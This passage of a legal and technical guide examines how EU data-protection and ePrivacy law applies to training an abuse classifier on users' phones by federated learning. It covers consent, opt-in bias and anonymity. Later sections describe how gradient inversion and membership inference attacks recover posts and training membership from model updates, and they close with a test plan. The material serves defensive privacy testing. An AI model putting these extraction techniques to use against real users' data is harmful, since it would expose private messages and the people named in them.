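Under paragraph 72 of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the search for less intrusive means takes account of the effects on both the controller and the people concerned. Under paragraph 73, the alternatives to consider are those that are reasonably available and achieve the purpose "just as effectively".

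The critics' best authority is a footnote in the same opinion. *Huber* (C-524/06) concerned a central German register of foreign nationals. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court on the case, thought local registers should replace the central one if they could do the job. The alternative did not have to be the most effective, since "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". On that view, central collection would be unlawful even if a federated classifier were somewhat worse, as long as it was still usable.

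The CJEU's judgment in December 2008 was more favourable to central systems than the Advocate General's opinion, which does not bind the Court. The judgment allowed the central register if, among other conditions, centralisation made the residence rules more effective in practice. The EDPB's phrase "just as effectively" is closer to the judgment than to the opinion. A platform can therefore defend central training by showing a real difference in performance, but convenience is not enough.

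Published studies disagree on whether federated training produces less accurate classifiers than central training. In simulations, Leonidou and colleagues found that federated training scored 9 to 18 AUC points lower, while Gala and colleagues found that it scored slightly higher. On Leonidou and colleagues' main dataset, the federated classifier ranked a harmless tweet above an abusive one in about 19% of random pairs, compared with 8% for the central classifier. Noise added to protect privacy would probably reduce accuracy further.

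The platform should therefore run its own comparison. It can take a labelled sample it already holds lawfully, divide it among simulated clients whose data differ as real users' would, and tune the central and federated classifiers with equal care. It should then compare their recall at the same rate of false alarms, separately for each language. If the central classifier clearly wins, that is good evidence that federated training on real phones would also do worse, because the simulation leaves out unreliable volunteers and lost connections. If the results are similar, only a pilot on real phones can show whether federated training is a workable alternative.

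Whether federated learning is less intrusive, as the critics' argument also assumes, depends on the content. For public posts, central training might use 86,000 posts that anyone could already read, with names removed. Federated training puts software on people's phones and may process more posts. An authority could reasonably find central training less intrusive, particularly since Opinion 28/2024 accepts that technical safeguards can help a platform pass the necessity test.

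Federated training on unreported direct messages is plainly less intrusive than having staff read them. That is a strong necessity argument against central collection, but it does not make the federated version lawful. The platform would still have to explain why it cannot use reported messages, public replies or a ready-made model. Bürgler is right that federated learning improves a controller's chances in the balancing test, but a platform reaches that test only after showing that the processing is necessary.

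### The impact assessment

The platform should record this comparison in its data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people, and specifically for large-scale processing of special-category data. Under guidelines endorsed by the EDPB, processing that shows two of nine warning signs will usually need one. Training on abusive posts from a million users shows two, large-scale processing and sensitive data. Federated learning may add a third, the innovative use of technology, so choosing it does not justify skipping the assessment.

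The joint report says that federated learning can help a controller show that its processing is proportionate, which every DPIA has to consider. But the platform also has to assess risks that a central design does not have. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's post from the ICO describes some, including an attacker who examines one client's update, watches the model change over time or manipulates it. The ICO recommends a "motivated intruder" test to check whether a determined person without special expertise could identify someone.

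The platform should keep evidence as well as a list of risks. Opinion 28/2024 says authorities should ideally check for the DPIA, any advice from the data protection officer, the measures taken at each stage, and reports showing who tested the model, when and how. A federated system needs this evidence for the app, the updates and the aggregator as well as the finished model. If the DPIA shows a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the platform to consult the authority before training starts. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend that by six weeks if the case is complex.

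## Getting permission to read devices and private messages

Even a thorough impact assessment does not entitle the platform to use people's phones. The ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC), a separate EU law on the privacy of electronic communications, protects what is on a person's device in Article 5(3) and the confidentiality of messages in Article 5(1). Training on public posts that the platform already holds on its servers triggers neither article. Federated training triggers Article 5(3) and, if it uses direct messages, probably Article 5(1) as well.

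Each member state has written the Directive into its own law and chosen who enforces it. In some countries the enforcer is not the data-protection authority (Mondaq, *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule*, 2023). The GDPR's one-stop-shop does not apply to these rules, so a platform with users in ten member states may have to deal with ten regulators.

### The consent rule for devices

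Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a company may store information on a user's device, or access information already stored there, only if the user has consented after receiving clear and comprehensive information. Consent is not required if the sole purpose of the storage or access is to transmit a communication, or if it is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

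Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, widely known as the cookie law, covers far more than cookies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) stress that it protects "information", a much wider term than personal data. For example, a virus planted on a phone intrudes on its owner's private sphere even if it contains no personal data. The CJEU had already confirmed in *Planet49* (C-673/17, October 2019), a case about cookies on a German lottery website, that the provision is not limited to personal data.

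The platform might be able to argue under the GDPR that nobody could learn anything about Ana from the model update her phone sends. Even if that argument succeeded, the platform would still need her consent, or an exemption, to put the training software on her phone and retrieve the result.

Article 5(3) also applies regardless of who put the information on the device. The posts in Ana's app came from the platform's servers, but once they are on her phone, the article protects them as it protects her photographs.

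### Each step of a training round

The guidelines do not discuss federated learning, but their reasoning covers each step of it.

| Step | Does Article 5(3) apply? | Could an exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The phone downloads the training code and the current model | Yes, this is storage, even if only in working memory | Not if the user asked only for messaging |
| The phone reports its battery level, connection type and number of labelled posts | Yes, the platform's code reads the values and sends them | Not if their purpose is to select phones for training |
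| The software trains on stored posts | Only if something derived from them leaves the phone, as it does in federated learning | No, for the same reason as the update |
| The phone sends its model update | Yes, this is access to stored information | No, unless the user requested a service that needs it |
| The phone downloads a finished classifier to filter messages | Yes, this is storage | Yes, if the user switched the filter on |

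The third step is the least obvious. According to the EDPB, the rule doesn't cover an app that uses information strictly inside the device, but it may apply once the information "or any derivation of this information" is accessed over the network. A model update is fairly literally a derivation. In the earlier example, Ana's phone sent back 0.80 for the word "clown" because strangers kept calling her one.

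The EDPB's passage on local processing says that when software on a user's device produces information and sends it back, the sender of the software gains access to stored information. By this reasoning, the update counts as stored information even if the phone has only just computed it. The EDPB also discusses malicious programs, such as hidden cryptocurrency miners, that use a device's processor for someone else's benefit. Distributing such a program over a network triggers the rule, even before the program returns any result. A training program that users know about is not malware, but it also uses their processors to compute something for somebody else.

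These passages come from the board's November 2023 consultation draft. The final version followed on 16 October 2024, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Scope of ePrivacy Directive* (2024), and Mondaq describes the changes as minimal. The EDPB's German edition (2025) still lists local processing among the examples.

Critics think the board went too far. Mondaq objects that if holding data briefly in working memory counts as storage, so does displaying almost anything in a browser or app, including an ordinary banner advert. Maldonado, in *Avoiding the scope of the ePrivacy Directive in advertising*, complains that the consent requirement now covers techniques that many people considered protective of privacy, including local processing. The board's guidelines do not bind courts, which might prefer a narrower reading. But even a narrower reading would probably cover federated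 training, because the platform deliberately places a model file on the phone and instructs the phone to send something back.

### Whether training is strictly necessary for messaging

The platform's best chance of avoiding a consent prompt is the exemption for services that the user requested. It could argue that users don't want to receive threats, so protection from abuse is part of the messaging service they ask for. The classifier that provides this protection becomes outdated unless the platform keeps retraining it. The main guidance on the exemptions, a 2012 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party (the EDPB's predecessor), also accepts some security cookies without consent, such as those that detect repeated failed logins.

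Under the same opinion, necessity is judged from the user's point of view, not the provider's. The test is whether the feature the user wanted would stop working without access to the device. The exemption therefore doesn't cover cookies that count a website's visitors, however useful the figures are to the site's owner, or security measures that protect services the user has not explicitly requested.

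Federated learning fails this necessity test almost by design, because each training round uses only a sample of phones. If the aggregator picks 1,000 phones from a million, the other 999,000 users can still send and receive messages as before. A user whose phone never took part would get the same service, which is also why the contract basis fails under the GDPR.

The exemption more plausibly covers a product whose purpose is joint training. People who install a browser add-on like the one Leonidou and colleagues designed, knowing that it trains a shared filter, have arguably requested that training. But a request that clear is close to consent, so the platform would gain little by relying on the exemption instead.

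Filtering that the user switches on fits the exemption well. If Ana turns on "hide abusive messages", the phone has to store a classifier and run it on incoming messages for the feature to work. If the scores never leave the phone, reading the messages falls outside Article 5(3) altogether. The exemption could probably also cover training that adapts the filter to Ana alone, such as training the personal last layers that Ye and colleagues kept on each device. It would stop covering the feature once the phone sent an update to improve the filter for everyone else, so the platform needs separate switches for filtering and for contributing to training.

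### Why direct messages are harder than public posts

Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications "without the consent of the users concerned", unless a law authorises it. Providers may still store messages as needed to deliver them.

Article 5(3) requires consent only from the user of the device, so Ana alone can let the software read her phone, though the platform still needs a GDPR legal basis for data about the people whose posts appear in her feed. Article 5(1) protects conversations and refers to "users" in the plural, so the natural reading is that everyone in a conversation has to agree. A public post has no such limited group of participants, because its author made it available to anyone.

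Messaging apps and webmail came under the Directive only on 21 December 2020, when a new EU definition of communications services took effect, according to recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). The definition excludes services in which messaging is a minor, ancillary feature. A chat box in a video game might therefore fall outside it, but direct messages on a social platform probably do not.

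A platform that trains a classifier on users' phones could argue that it intercepts nothing, because the messages have already arrived. Recital 27 of the ePrivacy Directive gives this argument some support, because it treats an email's transmission as complete when the addressee collects it. On that view, only Article 5(3) would protect a delivered message, and the recipient's consent would be enough.

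The 2026 regulation is a reason for caution. It lifts Article 5(1) for providers that scan messages for child sexual abuse, and its recitals describe scanning that sometimes uses historical data. The European Parliament and Council of the EU evidently thought that providers needed an exception for this. The regulation covers scanning by providers, not training on phones, so it doesn't settle whether such training needs an exception too. Until a court decides, the safer course is to get consent from both sides of the conversation.

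### The temporary exception for child sexual abuse material

When messaging services came under the Directive, those that had been voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material could no longer rely on the GDPR alone. The EU responded with Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary derogation that exempted this scanning from Article 5(1) and the related rule on traffic data. After an extension, it was due to end on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks on extending it again failed on 16 March. The derogation then expired.

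Regulation 2021/1232 is therefore no longer in force, but a replacement applies until 3 April 2028. The member states adopted it on 23 July 2026, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) notes that providers had no specific EU framework for this scanning between the two.

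The replacement does not help a platform that wants to train an abuse classifier:

- Its sole purpose is to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse material and to detect and report attempts to groom children. Threats and insults between adults are outside it.
- It excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of exempt services. Encrypted messages are also where federated learning has the most to offer.
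- Tools that scan text may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse, and must not be able to deduce the substance of a conversation.
- Providers must delete data at once if they find nothing suspicious. They may keep suspected material for up to 12 months, for a closed list of purposes such as reporting it, blocking an account or creating a digital fingerprint of a known image. Training a classifier is not on the list.

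The storage rules make it difficult for a provider to argue that training a grooming detector is part of using it, even if the detector cannot work without training, at least for messages taken from the service itself. Even for permitted scanning, the provider needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR, a DPIA and prior consultation with its supervisory authority, though some tools already in use have an eight-month grace period.

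The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's May 2022 proposal would have allowed authorities to order providers to scan. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* reports that the Council's 2025 position left those orders out, unlike the positions of the Commission and the Parliament, and that three-way talks began on 9 December 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content, Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*, the Danish presidency of the Council had proposed making voluntary scanning permanent instead.

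Encryption remains disputed. The Parliament added the encryption exclusion to the temporary regulation on 9 July, and France agreed to the text but called the wording "very broad". According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the Council accepted the exclusion to restore the rules quickly, without settling its position on the permanent law. Whatever the institutions agree, the proposal concerns child sexual abuse, so it would not authorise training a general abuse classifier.

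### What valid consent would look like

Consent under the Directive has to meet the GDPR standard. In *Planet49*, the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and that websites must tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can access them. A training setting that is on by default, as Google's is for Smart Reply, would not give the platform the consent it needs.

The platform should ask permission before the phone downloads any training code, and should do so on a separate screen from the switch for the filter. The request could read: "Help train our abuse filter? While your phone charges, the app would learn from public posts in your feed and send us changes to the filter. The posts would stay where they are. If you say no, nothing else in the app will change." Another screen should explain who receives the updates, how long the software keeps its copies and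 what someone might learn from an update.

"No" should be as easy to tap as "yes". Switching training off later should stop it at once and delete the local database and the training copy of the model. A phone's own permission prompts can't replace consent to train a classifier, because they only cover an app's access to things like the camera or the contacts.

For direct messages, the app could train only on conversations in which everyone had opted in. It would need to check this before every training round, since one person's withdrawal would exclude a conversation. Someone who sends threats could keep them all out of the training data by never opting in.

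### How opt-in skews the training population

Who opts in matters more than how many do. Suppose a platform has a million users, and the 100,000 who write in a minority dialect trust it less than the others do.

| | Main dialect | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Opt-in rate | 5% | 1% |
| Volunteers | 45,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all users | 90% | 10% |
| Share of volunteers | 97.8% | 2.2% |

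Suppose a word is an insult in the main dialect and a greeting in the minority one. Each main-dialect phone raises the word's abuse score by 0.05, each minority-dialect phone lowers it by 0.30, and all phones hold the same number of posts. If everyone took part, the average change would be +0.015. With only the volunteers it is +0.042, so the classifier learns to treat the greeting as abuse almost three times as fast. Most of the people it wrongly flags will be those who declined to take part.

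The aggregator could correct the imbalance by counting each minority-dialect phone five times. But then 1,000 people's labels represent 100,000 people's speech, and a phone with bad labels does five times the damage. The platform also has to know which group each phone belongs to, which a language setting may reveal for some dialects.

The problem is worse for direct messages, because both people must agree and their opt-in rates multiply. In a second invented example, a service carries a million two-person conversations, of which 20,000 are abusive. Ordinary users opt in at 5%, targets of abuse at 10% because they want a better filter, and abusers at 1%. Both people have agreed in 2,450 of the 980,000 ordinary conversations and in 20 of the abusive ones. The abusive share of the usable data falls from 2% to 0.8%, and the platform loses 99.9% of the abusive conversations. Real choices would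 not be independent, since friends may opt in together, but that would mostly add friendly conversations.

This problem does not arise with reported messages. A recipient who taps "report" has asked the app to send the message, so the exemption for requested services covers reading it from the phone, and the abuser cannot block this. Using the report for training needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, but it does not require a training program on anyone's phone.

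## Testing whether updates and models reveal personal data

Ana's consent lets the platform's code read her phone, but the numbers her phone sends back may still be personal data. If they are, the GDPR applies to everything the platform does with them. A federated system can hold personal data on the device, in the updates and in the trained model. The device needs no test, because the posts and messages on it are plainly personal data. The updates and the model contain only numbers, so the platform has to find out what someone could learn from them. The European Union's joint report on federated learning calls for the controller to do this when it first designs the system, because the result determines which safeguards the system needs.

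### When a trained model counts as anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that storing parameters instead of text does not by itself make a model anonymous, because training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model is not anonymous if someone can extract personal data from it by reasonable means.

Paragraph 43 sets two conditions. The likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that anyone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training set, so a platform cannot rely on a low average risk if its model reveals one unusual post.

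The controller must consider every means that it or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, time, technology and any additional information involved. That includes what could happen if the model leaked. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of a public one. But the controller must consider direct access to the parameters even if users normally see only the output.

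Paragraphs 49 to 58 list the evidence an authority may examine. Design evidence includes how the controller chose its sources, whether it pseudonymised and filtered the data, and whether it used training methods that discourage memorisation. The controller should also have audits or code reviews showing that its engineers built the model as planned, and results from tests against known attacks. Of the attacks the EDPB lists, reconstruction and membership inference are the most relevant to an abuse classifier. Reconstruction recovers training data, and membership inference determines whether a given person's data were in the training set.

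The list includes the ratio of training data to model parameters, which is easy to overlook. The standard version of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text, has about 110 million parameters. If the platform trained it on 86,000 posts, it would have nearly 1,300 parameters per post, which leaves plenty of capacity to memorise individual posts. This does not prove that the model has memorised any, since most of those parameters already encode general knowledge of language, but the platform should expect to be asked about it.

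None of these items is conclusive by itself. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the controller took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the controller has breached its accountability duty.

### Whose view of the data counts

The opinion deals with models, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which apply to any kind of data, are more useful for updates. The EDPB adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so a platform should check for a final text before relying on the details. Data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Identifying someone here means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

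Whether data is personal can depend on which organisation holds it, as the CJEU held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court accepted that such data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key to the codes and anonymous for one that does not. But the Board also had a duty to tell people who would receive their data, and the Court assessed that duty from the Board's position at the time of collection. The Board therefore had to name the recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

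According to the EDPB, whether data are personal for someone who processes them on a controller's behalf depends on the controller's perspective. If the platform hires a company to run the federated learning aggregator, the updates are personal data for that company whenever they are personal data for the platform, even if the company has never seen a user account. If a university received the updates for its own independent research, whether they were personal data for the university would depend on its own means of identifying users. The platform would still have to mention the university in its privacy notice.

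The test must also cover people who act without authorisation, such as rogue employees and hackers. The EDPB cautions against arguing that someone would have no motive to identify anyone, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A contract that forbids staff to inspect updates does not make the updates anonymous and can only supplement technical measures.

The draft then sets three criteria. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The first, no record isolation, requires that the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to one individual. The second, no linkage, concerns whether someone can match the data with other information about the same person. The third, no inference, rules out conclusions that are specific to one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on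 the data rather than general knowledge. The table lists these criteria as questions about federated learning.

| Criterion | One client's update | A sum of updates | A classifier that returns a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Does it describe a single person's device? | Does any part of it come from only one client? | Do any parameters reflect a single person? |
| No linkage | Can the platform match it to an account or a feed? | Can someone match that part to posts they can find? | Can someone match unusual scores to known posts? |
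| No inference | Can someone tell what the client read, or how its user labelled it? | Can someone tell what one client contributed? | Can someone tell that a post was in the training set? |

### Reading the words out of an update by hand

A language model cannot calculate with words directly, so its first layer, the embedding layer, is a table with one row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. For example, a toy classifier might have a vocabulary of eight words and two numbers in each row. To score a post, it averages the rows for the post's words, multiplies the two averages by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

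Suppose Ana's phone trains on one post, "Marta is drunk, drunk again", which she has labelled abusive. The classifier scores it 0.30 and the label counts as 1, so the error is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. With the standard loss function for this kind of classifier, the gradient (the slope that tells training which way to move each number) for a word's row is

gradient = (occurrences ÷ words in the post) × error × weights

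For a word that occurs once, that gives 1/5 × (−0.70) × (2, −1) = (−0.28, 0.14). Training multiplies this result by a learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts it from the row.

| Word | Occurrences | Gradient | Change that Ana's phone sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| again | 1 | (−0.28, 0.14) | (0.028, −0.014) |
| clown | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| drunk | 2 | (−0.56, 0.28) | (0.056, −0.028) |
| is | 1 | (−0.28, 0.14) | (0.028, −0.014) |
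| marta | 1 | (−0.28, 0.14) | (0.028, −0.014) |
| mosque | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| pharmacy | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| thanks | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Anyone who receives this update can list the words in the post by finding the rows that changed. The row for "drunk" changed twice as much as the others, so the word occurred twice. All the changes raise the post's score, so Ana must have labelled it abusive. Only the word order is missing, and few orders of these words make sense.

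A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of rows, and the model splits rare words into pieces. If Ana's phone trained on 100 posts, the update would reveal one combined word list instead of 100 separate ones. Several rounds of training on the phone would not hide the list, because a row that no post uses gets a gradient of zero at every step. Some training methods shrink all the parameters slightly, but an attacker can correct for this because the proportion is known. The changes get smaller as the classifier improves. If it had already scored Ana's post 0.99, the rows would have moved 70 times less, which is still easy to tell from zero.

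*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to earlier work by Melis and colleagues. The paper also describes a simple remedy, freezing the embedding layer so that training never changes it and the update leaves it out. Any platform that trains on phones should probably do this, although it stops only this one leak.

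Under the EDPB's draft criteria, an unprotected update from a single client, such as Ana's, is almost certainly personal data about her for the platform. The update is an isolated record because it comes from one device, and the platform can link it to the account that sent it. Even if the platform removed the account details, it could compare the word list with the feeds it had served to its users. The labels also support inferences about what Ana finds abusive. If the words point to a particular Marta, the update is personal data about her too. Encrypting the update on its way to the aggregator does not change this, because the aggregator decrypts it.

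### Recovering whole texts from the other layers

Even with the embedding layer frozen, the update contains the changes to all the other layers, and researchers have become much better at recovering text from those changes through attacks known as gradient inversion. According to the survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who can see the gradients can reconstruct the training data. The attacker invents some data, calculates the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the data until that gradient matches the real one.

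This works well for images, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text is harder, because an attacker can't gradually change "drunk" into "clown". The survey reports that a 2021 attack recovered up to half of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. LAMP, from 2022, did better by using a language model to discard implausible sentences.

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, turned the fixed vocabulary to the attacker's advantage. Modern language models begin by turning each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. For one part of the model's first main layer, the gradient G has the form

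G = Zᵀ · D

where the rows of Z are the vectors of the client's tokens and D holds the error signals. Every column of G is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors of tokens that the client used. If the client has fewer tokens than d, these sums fill only part of the d-dimensional space, and the vector of a token that the client did not use almost certainly lies outside that part. The attacker can test every token in the vocabulary this way, and then use the next layer to work out which tokens belong together and in what order.

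In one example, 32 short texts contained 391 tokens and d was 768. The test on the first layer cut the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The test on the second layer left exactly the 32 correct ones.

Two attacks from 2026 extend this approach. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, then selects the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual adjustment, which works better with imprecise numbers. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the recovered text matched the original. Li and Li's scores also reflect word order.

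| Attack | Model and texts | Texts behind the update | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | BERT, sentences from film reviews | 1, 4, 8 | 100, 67, 37 |
| Petrov and colleagues | GPT-2, the same kind of sentences | 16, 32, 64 | 100, 98, 3 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma, 16-token passages from Wikipedia | 1, 8, 16 | 91, 71, 60 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J, long film reviews | 4, 8, 16 | 89, 74, 76 |

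BERT and EmbeddingGemma process a whole text at once. GPT-2 and GPT-J process it from left to right, which helps the attacker rebuild a sentence token by token. The platform could base its classifier on either kind of model. The BERT and GPT-2 attacks in the table used the gradients of a two-way classification task, the kind of task an abuse classifier performs.

### What these attacks assume

The four sets of results assume an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives. The results are hard to dismiss as far-fetched because they do not require the platform to tamper with anything.

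A dishonest server can alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Kalikman and colleagues note that clients might detect this if they could inspect the model. A group of hospitals with their own engineers might be able to do that, but a phone user like Ana will not check the parameters her phone downloads. A platform should therefore also test what an intruder who had taken over the aggregator could recover.

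The gap between servers that only observe training and servers that alter the model may be closing. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that an observer who changes nothing can recover 94% to 100% of batches of up to 128 images from ImageNet, a standard image collection. An attacker who controls the model can recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred. The tests covered images and tabular data, so the figures don't directly measure the risk to text posts, but they are relevant to a platform that trains a classifier on users' photos. The attacker can also confirm which reconstructions are correct without access to the originals. That matters because the EDPB does not count an identification technique as effective if its user can only guess which results are right.

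Many of the highest scores come from small batches. The match against BERT fell from 100 with one sentence to 37 with eight, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. For GPT-2, the limit is the number of tokens. If a phone trains on 100 posts of 25 tokens each, or 2,500 tokens, a model with d = 768 would not allow exact recovery, but the much larger LLaMA-2, with d = 4,096, could. Petrov and colleagues matched at least 98% of the words in batches of 128 short texts on that model. A volunteer with only five posts has 125 tokens, well within both models' limits. The people who contribute the least text are therefore the most exposed, and the EDPB's test protects each of them.

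Petrov and colleagues, Li and Li, and Kalikman and colleagues all attacked models pretrained on general text, so their results do not depend on starting from random parameters. Most of the models had not yet been trained on the classification task, though, so the tests resemble an early round of federated training. To check whether this mattered, Petrov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 for two passes over the film-review data. With 32 sentences, the match fell only from 98 to 96.

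Most attacks also assume that the client reports its result after one training step, whereas in federated averaging it takes many steps first. The extra steps give only limited protection. With 16 sentences, ten passes over the data and four sentences per step, the attack by Petrov and colleagues still scored 95. Li and Li also recovered substantial text after several local steps. They found German about as vulnerable as English, while French and Italian were somewhat less vulnerable in large batches, probably because the model splits their words into more pieces. A platform should therefore test each of its main languages.

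Other ordinary features of training do not stop the attacks either. Feng and colleagues attacked BERT with the embedding layer frozen and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. In those conditions, their attack beat the best earlier one by up to 48.5 percentage points, though their highest recovery rate, 92.9%, came from an easier setting. Rounding the numbers in the update to half the usual precision reduced Kalikman and colleagues' score on EmbeddingGemma only from 72 to 66. Adding a very small amount of random noise cut their score for a single text from 91 to 48.

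The joint report's view that reconstruction may not be possible in most cases now looks too optimistic for phones that hold only a few short texts, though it was a reasonable summary in June 2025 across images, text and models of every size. An attacker can do harm even with a reconstruction that scores modestly, for example by recovering "Marta", "pharmacy" and "rehab" in the wrong order.

### When the aggregator sees only a sum

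Adding updates together helps only if enough clients take part. Feng and colleagues point out that if each client takes one training step, a round with m clients and b texts each is equivalent, for the attacker, to a single update from m × b texts. So eight phones with two posts each give no more protection than one phone with 16. A thousand phones with 100 posts each would give a sum over 100,000 posts, far more than the 128 texts in the largest batches the researchers tested.

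Unusual words can reveal personal data even after averaging. If the embedding layer is trainable and Ana's phone is the only one of the thousand with "Marta" in its posts, the row for "marta" contains only her contribution. Averaging shrinks the first number in that row from 0.028 to 0.000028, which an ordinary computer can easily store. Most first names are too common for this to reveal much, but a username or a local nickname may occur in very few posts, and anyone can search the public ones. Under the EDPB's draft, a whole dataset is personal data if a technique succeeds against even one person.

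Subtraction can also reveal personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a company that publishes the total salary of its six engineers, €550,000, while an internal report lists €480,000 for the five on one team. The sixth therefore earns €70,000. In the same way, someone who knew or controlled the updates from 999 of the 1,000 clients could subtract them from the total to get Ana's.

A phone that receives two successive versions of the shared model can subtract one from the other to get the weighted average of the updates, so the aggregator is not the only party that can see the sum. The platform has to judge what a sum could reveal to its own staff and to its volunteers, including a volunteer who joined to spy on the others.

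A sum of updates from many clients, with a frozen embedding layer, is much easier to defend as anonymous than a single update. But the platform has to show how many clients, at minimum, take part in each round, and that nobody can see individual updates before they are added together. Without a technical barrier such as secure aggregation, the platform receives each update individually, so adding them together afterwards doesn't protect them.

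### A classifier that returns only a score

In each round of federated learning, the aggregator sends the full model to every participating phone, so thousands of people may hold copies of its parameters. An on-device filter would reach even more people. This access weakens the apparent safety of a finished classifier that returns only a number for each post. For the purposes of Opinion 28/2024, a classifier trained this way resembles a public model more than an internal one.

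The main risk is membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker can compare the classifier's score for a post with the scores from similar models that were not trained on it. If the classifier's confidence is unusually high, the post was probably in the training set. Membership can be sensitive information. If the set consists of reported messages, for example, it reveals that the recipient reported the sender. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset about members of a rowing club, where learning that Alex's data were included reveals that Alex is a member.

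The success rate of a membership inference attack depends on how much the model has memorised, how large it is and how rare the post is. Results for image classifiers or chatbots are therefore a poor guide to a small abuse classifier. The EDPB names membership inference as an attack to test but does not say what success rate would make a model fail, so the platform needs to measure its own classifier and justify its own threshold.

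The platform should measure how many training posts an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, not the attack's overall accuracy. Suppose an attack on the earlier example, with 730 million posts a year and a training set of 86,000, finds half the training posts but wrongly flags 1% of the others as training posts. It would produce 43,000 true positives and about 7.3 million false ones, so any single match would have less than a 1% chance of being right. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the other posts, there would be about 7,300 false positives, and 85% of all its matches would be right. The platform should also allow for attackers who start with a short list of suspects, for whom even the first attack might be useful.

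A score can also reveal what the classifier has learned about a particular person. Suppose the classifier gives "I saw [name] today" an average score of 0.04 across 200 names and usernames, but 0.31 with the username of a woman whom other users have harassed for months. Anyone who saw these scores could infer that she appears in abusive posts, and the platform might start hiding harmless posts that mention her.

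The EDPB's draft suggests checking whether such an inference depends on her data by comparing a version that includes a person's records with one that leaves them out. If the score drops back to about 0.04 after the platform retrains the classifier without the posts about her, the original result came from her data and fails the inference criterion. If the score barely changes, the classifier has probably learned something general, for example that usernames of that form are common among spammers.

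### A test plan for the controller

The platform can run all of these tests before training on anyone's real phone. It would save effort to start with what the EDPB calls the simplified approach, which ignores differences between attackers and considers only whether an attack is possible. If an attack succeeds, the platform can then consider whether anyone who could obtain the data is reasonably likely to use that attack.

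1. List everyone who could obtain an update, a sum or the classifier, including the aggregator's operators, other volunteers and intruders, and note what else they know. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, for example any case in which an attacker recovers a name or a label and can tell that it is correct.
2. Create test clients from invented posts about invented people, so that the test itself involves no personal data. Give some clients one post, some five and some 100, and make a few the targets of heavy harassment. Cover every language in which the platform will train. Use the real app's model, learning rate, number of training steps and numerical precision.
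3. Attack single updates. Look for changed rows in the embedding layer, then run the strongest published attack for the type of model. Do this first with an honest server and then with one that sends out an altered model. Report the worst result for any client as well as the average.
4. Attack sums, using the smallest number of clients that the system will ever accept in a round. Plant a rare name on one phone and see whether it shows up. Repeat the test with the attacker controlling some of the other clients, and compare shared models from successive rounds.
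5. Attack the finished classifier. Train 20 copies, each with a random half of 1,000 planted posts, and measure how many planted posts an attacker can identify while wrongly accusing no more than one in 1,000 of the others. Test an attacker who has the parameters and one who sees only the scores. Then run the name test.
6. Ask someone outside the development team to repeat the most important tests. Keep the code, the settings and the failures as well as the successes with the DPIA.

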